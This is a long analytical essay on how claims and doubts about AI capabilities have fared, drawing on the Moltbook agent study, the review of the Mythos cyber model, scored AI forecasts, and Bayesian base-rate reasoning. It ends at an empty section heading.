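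Security researchers soon found Moltbook's database unprotected. It showed that about 17,000 human accounts ran the claimed 1.5 million agents, and reporters found that anyone could post as any agent. People could therefore have written the famous posts, and Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to establish whether they had.

Li's method relies on the timing of posts. The agents' software wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent should post fairly regularly unless its owner keeps intervening. Li measured regularity with the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 4 hours give about 0.1. Gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 11, 0.5 and 8 hours have a similar average but give about 1.15. Li took values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values above 1 as a sign of human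 influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15% scored below 0.5 and 55% scored above 1.

Li then traced six viral phenomena to the first agent that posted each one.

| Phenomenon | First poster's timing | Fall in frequency after the site restarted | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human involvement |
| Crustacean religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human involvement |
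| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human involvement |
| Anti-human manifestos | In between | 7.2-fold | Human involvement |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site's own instructions |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

After a 44-hour shutdown, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the restart, 88% of the agents that posted had irregular timing. Li treats this as the main confirmation of the method, since timing had no clear relation to an agent's writing or its owner's profile.

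The confirmation is weaker than it sounds. To explain those first six hours, Li says that regular agents came back late because their owners had to notice the outage. But to explain a high share of regular agents over the following days, Li says elsewhere in the paper that they needed no reconnecting and resumed before people did. These explanations cannot both be right. Irregular timing also does not show that a person wrote a post, because an owner might just have told the agent to say something. The talk of manifestos might also have faded after a week on any site.

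The stronger conclusion is that none of the six phenomena began with an agent that was clearly running by itself, so none is good evidence of what such agents do when left alone. Another study, *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), found that activity on Moltbook followed many of the same statistical patterns as human communities. This doesn't show whether the agents were acting on their own, because the patterns could appear if agents had learned to imitate people or if people were running the agents.

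Dismissing the whole site as a hoax would also be wrong, because tens of thousands of agents did read and answer one another's posts. Most of what they did was dull. About 94% of comments were direct replies to a post that led to no further exchange, and when one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated only about 1% of the time.

How long these false or inflated claims lasted depended mainly on who had the evidence.

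| Claim | What exposed it | Time to the first serious challenge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 solved ten open problems | The owner of the list explained "open" | Hours |
| AI CUDA Engineer's fast kernels | Users ran the published code | About a day |
| A-Lab's 41 new materials | Chemists re-read the published X-ray data | Days |
| Moltbook's independent agents | Researchers examined the database and posting times | Days |
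| Nate's automatic shopping | Reporters and prosecutors obtained company records | About four years |

### Half of a claim about hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic said its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was a leap forward in finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The company gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their programs first. Some people suspected that the claimed danger was marketing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and treated the two skills separately. For example, finding a weakness might mean noticing a line of code that lets too much data into memory, while exploiting it means working out what data to send to gain control.

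The claim about exploiting weaknesses held up. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one scale and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also found an improvement over earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many stages.

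Many sceptics had pointed to real tests on which GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview. Some of those tests had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos, and others were too easy to separate the two models. The sceptics were therefore right about the early version but wrong about the one Anthropic had given to its partners.

It was much less clear how far Mythos had improved at finding weaknesses. The number of serious weaknesses reported at 21 organisations in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in computing credits for the search, and an older model given the same credits might have found many of the same weaknesses. A security start-up said even small, freely available models could recognise several of the weaknesses Anthropic had publicised, although recognising a weakness may be easier than finding it.

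The maintainers of curl, a heavily tested program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners when they tried Mythos. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. That may mean the earlier tools were nearly as good, or that curl had few flaws left to find. To find out which, someone would have to give Mythos and an older model the same unexamined code and the same budget. When Epoch AI wrote its review, the benchmarks for finding weaknesses in source code were already too easy to distinguish the best models from one another.

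## How dated forecasts of AI turned out

People mostly remember AI forecasts that failed badly, such as Herbert Simon's prediction that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. Sets of forecasts recorded in advance and scored later give a fairer picture because they include the ones that came true. These sets contain errors in both directions. Many scientists in the 1960s and 1970s expected human-level AI too soon, and company executives later made the same mistake about driverless cars. Since 2021, forecasters have more often underestimated progress, especially in mathematics.

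### Always twenty years away

Researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of AI, collected 257 predictions about AI published since 1950. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. The dates often differed by 50 years or more. About a third of the forecasts (34 of 95) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years in the future.

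The paper also reported that experts' predictions looked like everybody else's, but this finding came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person had reached the prediction, where "expert authority" was one of eight entries. That entry appeared 62 times, the same as the number of "experts" in the paper. Five people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were counted as both experts and non-experts because they had made several predictions in different ways. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and said Grace had found the mistake because the data were public.

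Armstrong then sorted the forecasts by the forecasters' actual fields. The numbers in each group are small.

| Forecasters | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, but the table can't show which group was right. People who expect general AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it.

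Fifteen of the 95 predictions had already failed by 2012. These failures don't show that forecasters tend to be too optimistic, because until human-level AI exists, only forecasts that put it too early can fail. Nobody could yet have refuted a 1970 prediction that it would take 500 years.

### What the pioneers said

Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, found that people often exaggerate the early hype when they retell it. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". In the same passage, he expected people to keep many jobs that involved rough surroundings or face-to-face contact, because machines would have the smallest advantage there. He may not have had a machine with general human intelligence in mind, but he was still wrong about what machines would be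 able to do by 1980.

In 1970, the reporter Brad Darrach published a more extreme prediction in *Life* magazine, quoting Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. He had an obvious reason to deny it, but the article was unreliable in other ways. It called Alan Turing "Ronald" and said a Stanford robot could travel about the moon for months, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

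Some early forecasts of AI really were too optimistic. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be tackling the hardest problems in science by 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. In 1967 Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

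A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI gives a better idea of what the field as a whole believed. Of those surveyed, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer. The 59% who expected it by 2022 were wrong, but the typical researcher was far more cautious than the quotation in *Life* suggests.

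Muehlhauser also doubts that the AI boom of the early 1980s repeated the same error. Companies and governments were mostly excited about "expert systems", programs that copied a specialist's decisions on one narrow task. The collection he examined, a later version of the Singularity Institute's, contained only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992.

### Twelve per cent, or fifty

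Forecasts of test scores are easier to judge because the results are known within a few years. In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt set up a contest with prizes for predicting the best scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best system then scored 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% by 30 June 2022 and just over 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%, roughly what the forecasters had expected for 2025.

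The forecasters also predicted 57.1% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and the result was about 68%. Like the previous result, this was far outside the range they had thought likely. Their forecast for a video test was also somewhat too low, but their forecast for a test of whether a program can recognise images altered to cause errors was too high.

Google released its 50.3% result, from a model called Minerva, on the day the forecasts were for. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic if it had been for one day earlier.

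Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he reports that the MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. The MMLU result fell at the 66th percentile. Two good forecasts could be luck, but he had also written down his reasons, and most of the improvements he expected occurred. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better than he did. The contest's forecasters again predicted much too low a score on MMLU.

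A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 people. Some were experts in AI or other fields, and some were *superforecasters*, people with a strong record of predicting many kinds of events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* lists the probabilities they gave to four results that AI later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
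|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These forecasters expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove at least 30 times as much in 2024 as the machines actually removed, and they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. So they did not simply distrust new technology. Over all 38 questions with known answers, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

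Forecasts for the end of 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 survey respondents, most of whom had some experience in AI.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
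| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Some of the forecasters had an advantage because OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath score to 24%, around the time of the survey. Respondents were also unusually bullish, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who gave later dates did at least as well on these questions, so the results don't vindicate the earlier dates. Someone can expect test scores to rise quickly and still think they are weak evidence of when machines will replace workers.

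### Thirty-two milestones

In 2016 Katja Grace, who found the spreadsheet error, surveyed 352 AI researchers about when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. In June 2023 Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared their median dates with what had happened and judged the researchers "just right". By his count, they had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. The dates in his table suggest seven or eight too early, depending on how one treats a half-year difference, but the errors still look fairly balanced. The researchers had correctly predicted 2019 for top-level poker and 2023 for a good high-school history essay.

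Alexander was much less impressed by Grace's repeat survey in the summer of 2022. By June 2023, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all before their new median dates. This was partly inevitable, because the earliest new date was 2024 and no forecast could yet have proved too optimistic. But the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early. Some had even happened before the survey. For example, a program had beaten leading poker players in 2019, yet the new median date for that milestone was 2027.

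Alexander suspects that many researchers pick a distance into the future that sounds reasonable rather than working out a date. If "about six years" is a natural way of saying "hard but possible", people will say 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. If the milestone is then reached in 2023, the first forecast will look much better than the second, though both came from the same habit. The typical median date moved three years later between the surveys, which is halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same distance.

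He also found that small changes of wording had a large effect. In the 2016 survey, the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than workers was 2061, but it was 2138 when the question was about every occupation instead. The 77-year gap makes it unlikely that the answers expressed a settled view. More recent forecasts of human-level AI still differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert gave 2050 for AI that beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical job, assuming it comes this century. The 2025 survey's median for a harder milestone was twenty years earlier.

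Alexander's verdict on the 2016 survey now needs a large correction for mathematics. The researchers' median forecast for when AI would prove theorems worthy of a top journal was 2066. AI met that standard in May 2026, when OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture. The 2016 forecast was 40 years too late, and the 2022 survey's forecast of 2037 was 11 years too late.

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, also underestimated how well AI would do at mathematics, though by much less. In January 2026 she listed five easier tasks and five harder ones, and gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing each harder one. If those probabilities were right, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones.

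Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores Cotra's forecasts as of 13 August. AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad, and had probably done a third, making a simple visual novel. Among the harder tasks, it had arguably produced mathematics fit for a top journal, though some people doubted that it could write the paper by itself. These results were close to what her probabilities implied, with more than four months of the year left. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected.

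### Driverless cars and paying customers

Another of Cotra's easier tasks was organising a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, including the invitations, food and decorations. She found no public example of an AI doing this from start to finish, although AI seemed able to do each part. Practical jobs can take much longer to automate than their parts suggest, because a system has to handle every awkward case without human help.

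*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) tracks 20 predictions about self-driving cars that company executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's scoring none of those had come true, even late.

Brooks made his own predictions in January 2018, many of them in the form "no earlier than" a given year. This form favours a sceptic, because the prediction counts as right even if the event never happens. He predicted, for example, that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let passengers freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he accepted that Waymo, Google's sister company, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". He did not count it, because remote staff advised the cars when they got stuck and the choice of stopping places was still limited.

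Brooks's objection has some force. Companies had promised cars that needed no human help, and paying people to assist them reduces the savings from removing the driver. But the car does most of the driving, so the remote staff are not like the chess player inside the Turk, and passengers can get a ride without a driver. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a review from mid-2026, Brooks agrees to count Waymo-style services when judging another prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. That prediction looks safe, since Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. If he applied the looser definition to his 2032 prediction, it would probably be wrong by seven or eight years.

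His scoring is generous elsewhere too. He predicted that the next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as fulfilling that prediction. But language models are deep learning, as his own account of how they work shows.

Forecasters sometimes underestimate how quickly people will use AI. The 2025 survey predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together be earning at a rate of $16 billion a year by December, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of the correct one, about $6.4 billion. Even if revenue had tripled from the correct figure, as some of the more optimistic respondents expected, it would have reached only $19.2 billion.

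The difference from driverless cars is probably that a chatbot's customers can start using it the same day and can put up with mistakes that would be unacceptable in a car. Progress on physical tasks has mostly stayed slow. In 2018 Brooks said that before 2028 robots would not help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. By mid-2026 he had seen no solid demonstration of a robot helping with even one.

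### Five milestones from one chatbot

One event can decide many of the forecasts in these surveys, so they are not all separate tests of whether people underestimate AI. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released three months after the 2022 survey, met five of the nine milestones that came early. It also accounts for three of the six that Alexander counted as early in the 2016 survey. If the first such chatbot had appeared in 2027, the researchers surveyed in 2016 would have been too optimistic about all five milestones.

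Forecasters also make similar mistakes because they read the same papers and often know one another. Muehlhauser found that 46 of 65 forecasts of human-level AI came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Some of the evidence also overlaps, since Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament both used the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and at least one tournament forecaster cited the contest's results as a reason not to underestimate progress.

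The *correlation* between forecasts' errors, written *ρ*, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. If *n* equally uncertain forecasts have an average error correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as precise as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent forecasts. The forecasts for the 32 milestones are therefore equivalent to about four independent forecasts if the correlation is 0.2, and about two if it is 0.5.

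Better language models helped with all four AI results in the tournament, so the results were not independent. If they had been, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, which would make their judgement look hopeless. If the results were so closely linked that the olympiad gold could come only after the other three, the chance of all four would be the same as the chance of the gold alone, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. That is still a bad miss, but a sensible forecaster who makes many predictions will have a few like it.

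The failed predictions of the 1960s also call for caution, because they came from a small group of scientists who shared the same hopes for the same methods. Surveying another thousand researchers in 2022 would have shown more precisely what the field believed that summer, but it would have added very little evidence about whether forecasters usually expect too much or too little of AI.

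## What rates of error the cases support

Twenty of the best-documented cases do not justify starting from either doubt or belief when judging a new claim about machine intelligence. Most of them became famous through somebody's mistake, so they don't show how often such claims, or doubts about them, turn out to be wrong in general.

### Twenty cases

The table has three categories of dispute: whether the behaviour occurred as reported, what produced it, and whether it carried over to other tasks. Five of the doubts fit none of these, because each was about a whole class of machines, including ones nobody had built yet.

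| Case | Kind | Question in dispute | What settled it | Time taken | Did a later machine do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Turk plays chess, 1770 | Claim | What produced it | A former operator told a magazine | 64 years | Yes |
| No machine can play chess, 1836 | Doubt | Future machines | Torres Quevedo's endgame machine | About 76 years | Yes |
| Clever Hans does sums, 1904 | Claim | What produced it | Questioners who did not know the answer | 5 months | Does not apply |
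| The perceptron can learn to see and translate, 1958 | Claim | Carrying over | Theorems about one trained layer | 11 years | Yes |
| Samuel's program has mastered checkers, 1962 | Claim | Carrying over | Losses to stronger players | 1 to 4 years | Yes |
| Chess programs are near their limit, 1965 | Doubt | Future machines | Mac Hack VI's tournament games | 2 years | Yes |
| Many-layered perceptrons are "sterile", 1969 | Doubt | Future machines | Networks trained by backpropagation | 17 years | Yes |
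| PARRY converses like a patient, 1972 | Claim | What produced it | A version with random replies | 1 year | Yes |
| Deep Blue had human help, 1997 | Doubt | What produced it | Other programs chose the same moves | 20 years, for Kasparov | Deep Blue had done it |
| Watson can guide cancer care, 2011 | Claim | Carrying over | Use in hospitals | 10 years | Unclear |
| Programs detect COVID-19 in X-rays, 2020 | Claim | Carrying over | X-rays from other hospitals | Months | Unclear |
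| No model trained only on text can add, 2020 | Doubt | Future machines | GPT-3's scores | None, as GPT-3 came first | GPT-3 had already done it |
| Image models cannot combine parts as told, 2022 | Doubt | Future machines | A bet on five prompts | 3 years | Yes, for those prompts |
| GPT-3.5 follows false beliefs, 2023 | Claim | Carrying over | Slightly altered stories | Weeks | Mostly |
| GPT-4 scores 100% on MIT questions, 2023 | Claim | What produced it | Students examined the method | 9 days | Mostly |
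| The A-Lab made 41 new materials, 2023 | Claim | Whether it occurred | Chemists re-read the X-ray data | 2 months | Unclear |
| An AI speeds up chip programs up to 100 times, 2025 | Claim | Whether it occurred | Users ran the code | About a day | Unclear |
| Models cannot write olympiad proofs, 2025 | Doubt | Carrying over | The next olympiad | 4 months | Yes |
| Reasoning models collapse on long puzzles, 2025 | Doubt | What produced it | Solvable puzzles and shorter steps | Days to 5 months | Partly |
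| GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems, 2025 | Claim | What produced it | The list's owner explained "open" | Hours | Yes |

Twelve of these are claims and eight are doubts. Almost all were at least partly wrong when people made them. The clearest exception is the finding about olympiad proofs, which was right about the models tested.

All five doubts that covered future machines turned out to be wrong, but a list of settled cases could not include any doubts of this kind that were right. One chess-playing machine is enough to refute the claim that no machine can play chess, but a century without one would not prove it.

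People seem to correct their mistakes much faster than they used to. The improvement is partly real, since anyone can now run published code or look up an old paper within hours. But a false claim from 2025 could appear in the table only if somebody had already exposed it, so any that will take ten years to expose are missing.

Later machines did what five of the twelve claims described and most of what two others described. This fits Gelman's observation that AI hype often comes true late. The wait was under three months for the Erdős problems and well over a century for the Turk's chess.

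### Correct verdicts and failed attempts

The table cannot give an error rate because it leaves out nearly all the correct verdicts. Its twelve false claims would be half of the total if people had made 24 prominent claims about machines, but about one in 800 if they had made 10,000.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes a survey of 210 animal researchers that tried to estimate how much of their field's work goes unpublished. The median respondent had published, or expected to publish, 80% of their studies, and 29 people gave negative or uninteresting results as a reason for not publishing. Companies have even less reason to report their machines' failures.

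Two sets of ten mathematics problems from 2026 show why it matters who selects the results. Mathematicians chose the February set from their own unpublished research. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that experts accepted about five solutions from an internal OpenAI model and six from Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent. On 1 August, OpenAI released results on ten open problems, all with Lean certificates. OpenAI's models had improved since February, but the company also chose which results to release, so the August set can't be used to calculate a success rate.

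Google DeepMind ran Gemini on 700 Erdős problems marked open, and it settled 13. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate, because the 13 include old solutions found in the literature and nobody had independently checked that all 700 problems were open. *From Solvers to Research* counts five of the 13 as new, while *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* counts four.

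### A fair sample

To measure how often people are right about machines, researchers would have to collect claims and doubts before anyone knew how they would turn out. They might take every capability claim in five companies' press releases from one year, and every statement at one conference that models cannot do something. They would have to keep the dull ones. For each statement, they would record the machine, the task and the date, then apply a check chosen in advance. The people scoring the results should not know who made each statement. Unresolved cases would need their own category, because dropping them would skew the results towards statements that are easy to check.

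Adamczewski and Bloom came close to this for one kind of task when they gave models 68 open problems chosen in advance. They put the expected cost of solving one at roughly $10,000.

The share of problems a machine solves differs from the share of claims about it that are true. Suppose a system tries 1,000 problems and solves 30. If its developers announce only solutions that the proof checker Lean has accepted, nearly all their announcements will be true. If they use a weaker checker that accepts every right solution and 3% of the wrong ones, they will announce 30 right solutions and about 29 wrong ones, even though the system is equally capable. *Bolzano* (2026), which reports 3,800 automated attempts at open problems, accordingly says that people must still assess what its system produces.

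A small sample would give only a rough estimate of the error rates, even if it were fair. Suppose that 20 errors about machines, drawn at random from all such errors, included eight false dismissals, or 40%. The 95% interval, a range built by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time, would run from about 22% to 61%, so false dismissals could be a minority of errors or a clear majority. With 80 out of 200, the interval would still run from 33% to 47%. For Adamczewski and Bloom's two solutions out of 68, it runs from about 1% to 10%.

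These intervals also assume that the cases are independent, which doubts about the same few language models are not.

### Which cases are comparable?

The base rate for a new claim depends on which earlier cases are counted. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians had checked the proof. This claim can be grouped with OpenAI's other claims about Erdős problems, including a mistaken one seven months earlier, or with proofs checked by that many outside mathematicians, which are rarely wrong. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such groups the *reference-class problem*.

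The reference class problem arises when probability is defined as a frequency. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek (2007) argues that it also arises for other accounts of probability, including some that treat probability as a degree of belief. He suggests that probability is always conditional, so "how likely is this claim?" is incomplete until we add "given what?" This removes the puzzle of which class gives the one true probability but, as Hájek accepts, does not tell a reader which facts to use.

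The kind of evidence offered for a claim about a machine probably matters more than the company making the claim. In a staged demonstration, the exhibitor chooses the task and can choose the best run. Maelzel even chose when to open each door of the Turk's chest. There is no useful error rate for demonstrations because nobody has a complete list of them.

A benchmark score is harder to stage, but it can still be inflated. Kapoor and Narayanan's sources found leakage in 55% of the machine-learning studies they checked, though reviewers tend to check where they suspect problems. On school mathematics, by contrast, leading models did as well on new problems as on public ones. The error rate also depends on the claim, because a claim that the score is too high will be true far more often than a claim that the ability is missing.

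Checked proofs have a much better record. By 10 October 2026, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs from a collection of 372 results. A single error rate averaged across proofs, benchmark scores and demonstrations would not describe any of them accurately.

A narrow class is more relevant than a broad one but contains fewer cases. "AI disproofs of famous geometry conjectures that outside mathematicians have checked" fits the May announcement very well but may contain only one case. "Open Erdős problems" is a broad class, and the mathematician Terence Tao says their difficulty varies by "several orders of magnitude", according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. Many of the easier ones had never received serious study, so a problem that stayed open for 50 years may have been ignored. Others were hard, including one that, according to Physics World, mathematicians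 had worked on for 60 years before Liam Price gave it to GPT-5.4 Pro.

A sensible response is to try several reasonable classes. If they all suggest that about 80% of such claims are true, the choice of class hardly matters. If one suggests 20% and another 90%, the reader should rely much more on checks of the particular claim.

### How much a check should change the probability

Bayes' rule combines the base rate with the evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that one claim in three is true, so 300 claims include 100 true ones and 200 false ones. A strict check passes 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. Then 90 true claims and 20 false ones pass, so the probability that a passing claim is true is 90/110, or about 82%.

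Now suppose the check passes 60% of false claims. It lets through 90 true claims and 120 false ones, so a pass raises the probability that a claim is true only to 90/210, or about 43%. Testing an X-ray program only on images from its own collection is a weak check of this kind.

A second strict check can help a great deal if it makes its mistakes independently of the first. A claim that passes both is then about 98% likely to be true. But if the checks share a flaw, the second may add nothing. For example, if a model reads X-rays using a shortcut that works at two hospitals, testing it at the second may not reveal the problem.

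The same rule applies to doubts, with a failed test as the evidence. Suppose half of the models tested lack an ability, and 95% of those models fail a fair test, as do 10% of the rest. A failure then raises the probability that a model lacks the ability from 50% to 90%. If an unrelated obstacle causes 70% of the capable models to fail, a failure raises that probability only to 58%.

Millière and Rathkopf describe an obstacle of this kind in tests of grammar. Researchers can show a language model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask it to reply with the number of the better sentence. They can also directly compare the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences. The two methods give different results, and the direct comparison often gives better ones. A model may therefore give the grammatical sentence a higher probability and still reply with the wrong number.

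Too little computing can have the same effect. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can process a question internally for more or fewer rounds before answering. It had to fill in what was "too big" in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars. It favoured "jars" after a few rounds, but the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

A failed test is especially weak evidence that no machine will ever do the task. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that no model will manage it in the next ten years. Today's model is certain to fail if no model will succeed in that time, but it might still have a 90% chance of failing if a later one will. Its failure then raises the probability that no model will succeed from 50% to only 53%. For this reason, Dreyfus's sound observations of the chess programs of 1965 were weak evidence about later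 programs.

| Evidence | Statement | Before | Chance of this evidence if the statement is true | Chance if it is false | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a strict check | The claim is true | 33% | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| Passes a weak check | The claim is true | 33% | 90% | 60% | 43% |
| Fails a fair test | This model lacks the ability | 50% | 95% | 10% | 90% |
| Fails a test with an obstacle | This model lacks the ability | 50% | 95% | 70% | 58% |
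| Today's model fails | No model will do it in ten years | 50% | 100% | 90% | 53% |

### Starting from doubt

Many people think doubting every new claim is safest, because extraordinary claims usually fail. Animal psychologists have argued about a similar rule since 1894, when Conwy Lloyd Morgan wrote that nobody should explain an animal's behaviour by a "higher" mental faculty if a "lower" one would do.

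In *Against Morgan's Canon*, the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick separates several versions of the rule. Under a strong version, researchers should accept the simpler explanation whenever it fits the data. Under a weaker one, they need only hold off on accepting the more sophisticated explanation. For machines, this is the difference between saying "the model cannot reason" and "nobody has shown that it can".

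The caution built into ordinary statistics supports only the second statement. Andrews and Huss, in *Assumptions in animal cognition research*, point out that researchers learn to treat making a false claim as worse than failing to make a true one. But a researcher who says that chimpanzees lack an ability they have is also making a false claim. Andrews and Huss find that some sceptics call themselves undecided and then publish flat denials.

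Defenders of doubt often say that people are too quick to see minds in animals, which is probably true of machines as well. Fitzpatrick replies that staying neutral would correct this bias, while leaning the other way creates a new one. He accepts that some abilities are unlikely from the start, and that fruit flies, for example, probably have brains too small for thinking about their own thoughts. But that is a judgement about one species, whereas a general rule of doubt would apply equally to chimpanzees.

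A default explanation can also produce the evidence that seems to support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the worry that if researchers credit simple learning whenever the evidence is undecided, simple learning will look more common than it is, which will then seem to justify the default. Likewise, someone who classifies every unclear AI result as a trick will build up a long list of tricks that seems to support doing so.

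Someone who doubted every claim would have been right about all twelve in the table of cases, but only because the table contains no true claims. They would have been wrong about AlphaGo and the unit distance conjecture.

### Starting from belief

Forecasts recorded in advance are better evidence than the repeated failure of predictions that "AI will never do that." Those failures lead other people to presume that new claims are true, but a prediction of "never" can only be refuted or remain open, so a string of refutations is weaker evidence than it looks. Since 2021, recorded forecasts have more often been too low than too high, especially in mathematics, so it is reasonable to expect machines to keep improving quickly at similar tasks.

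Earlier doubters' mistakes are no reason to believe that a particular machine works today. Executives made 18 predictions about self-driving cars that were due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's scoring, none had come true. A hospital that bought Watson for Oncology because doubters had been wrong about chess would have wasted its money.

### Weighing the evidence

Fitzpatrick prefers a rule he calls *Evidentialism*, which says we should endorse an explanation only if the evidence favours it over the alternatives, whether simpler or more sophisticated. He quotes the philosopher Elliott Sober, who wrote that the only "prophylactic" we need is "empiricism". Millière and Rathkopf apply Sober's remark to language models.

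The probability that a claim is true also depends on how often similar claims are true, not only on the evidence in the case. If one such claim in 100 is true, a pass on the strict check described above raises the probability to only 8%, not 82%. Sakana's engineers should therefore have distrusted a 100-fold speed-up even after it passed their check.

Fitzpatrick avoids this mistake by counting any relevant information as evidence, including what researchers know about related species. In *Experiment and Animal Minds*, the philosopher Irina Mikhalevich (2015) similarly proposes starting from the hypothesis with the best evidence instead of the simplest one. For machines, that means starting with a base rate from comparable cases and adjusting it as far as the checks justify. A reader who knows only a claim's class should use the base rate, not 50%.

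People's initial estimates matter much less when the check is good. Suppose a sceptic gives a claim a 10% chance of being true and an enthusiast gives it 60%. If the claim passes the strict check, the sceptic should raise that to 50% and the enthusiast to 93%. If it passes a check that accepts 99.9% of true claims and 0.1% of false ones, both should be above 99%. This may be why people argue so much about their attitudes to AI when the evidence is a demonstration, but argue little about whether a proof in Lean is correct.

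### Old cases and new machines

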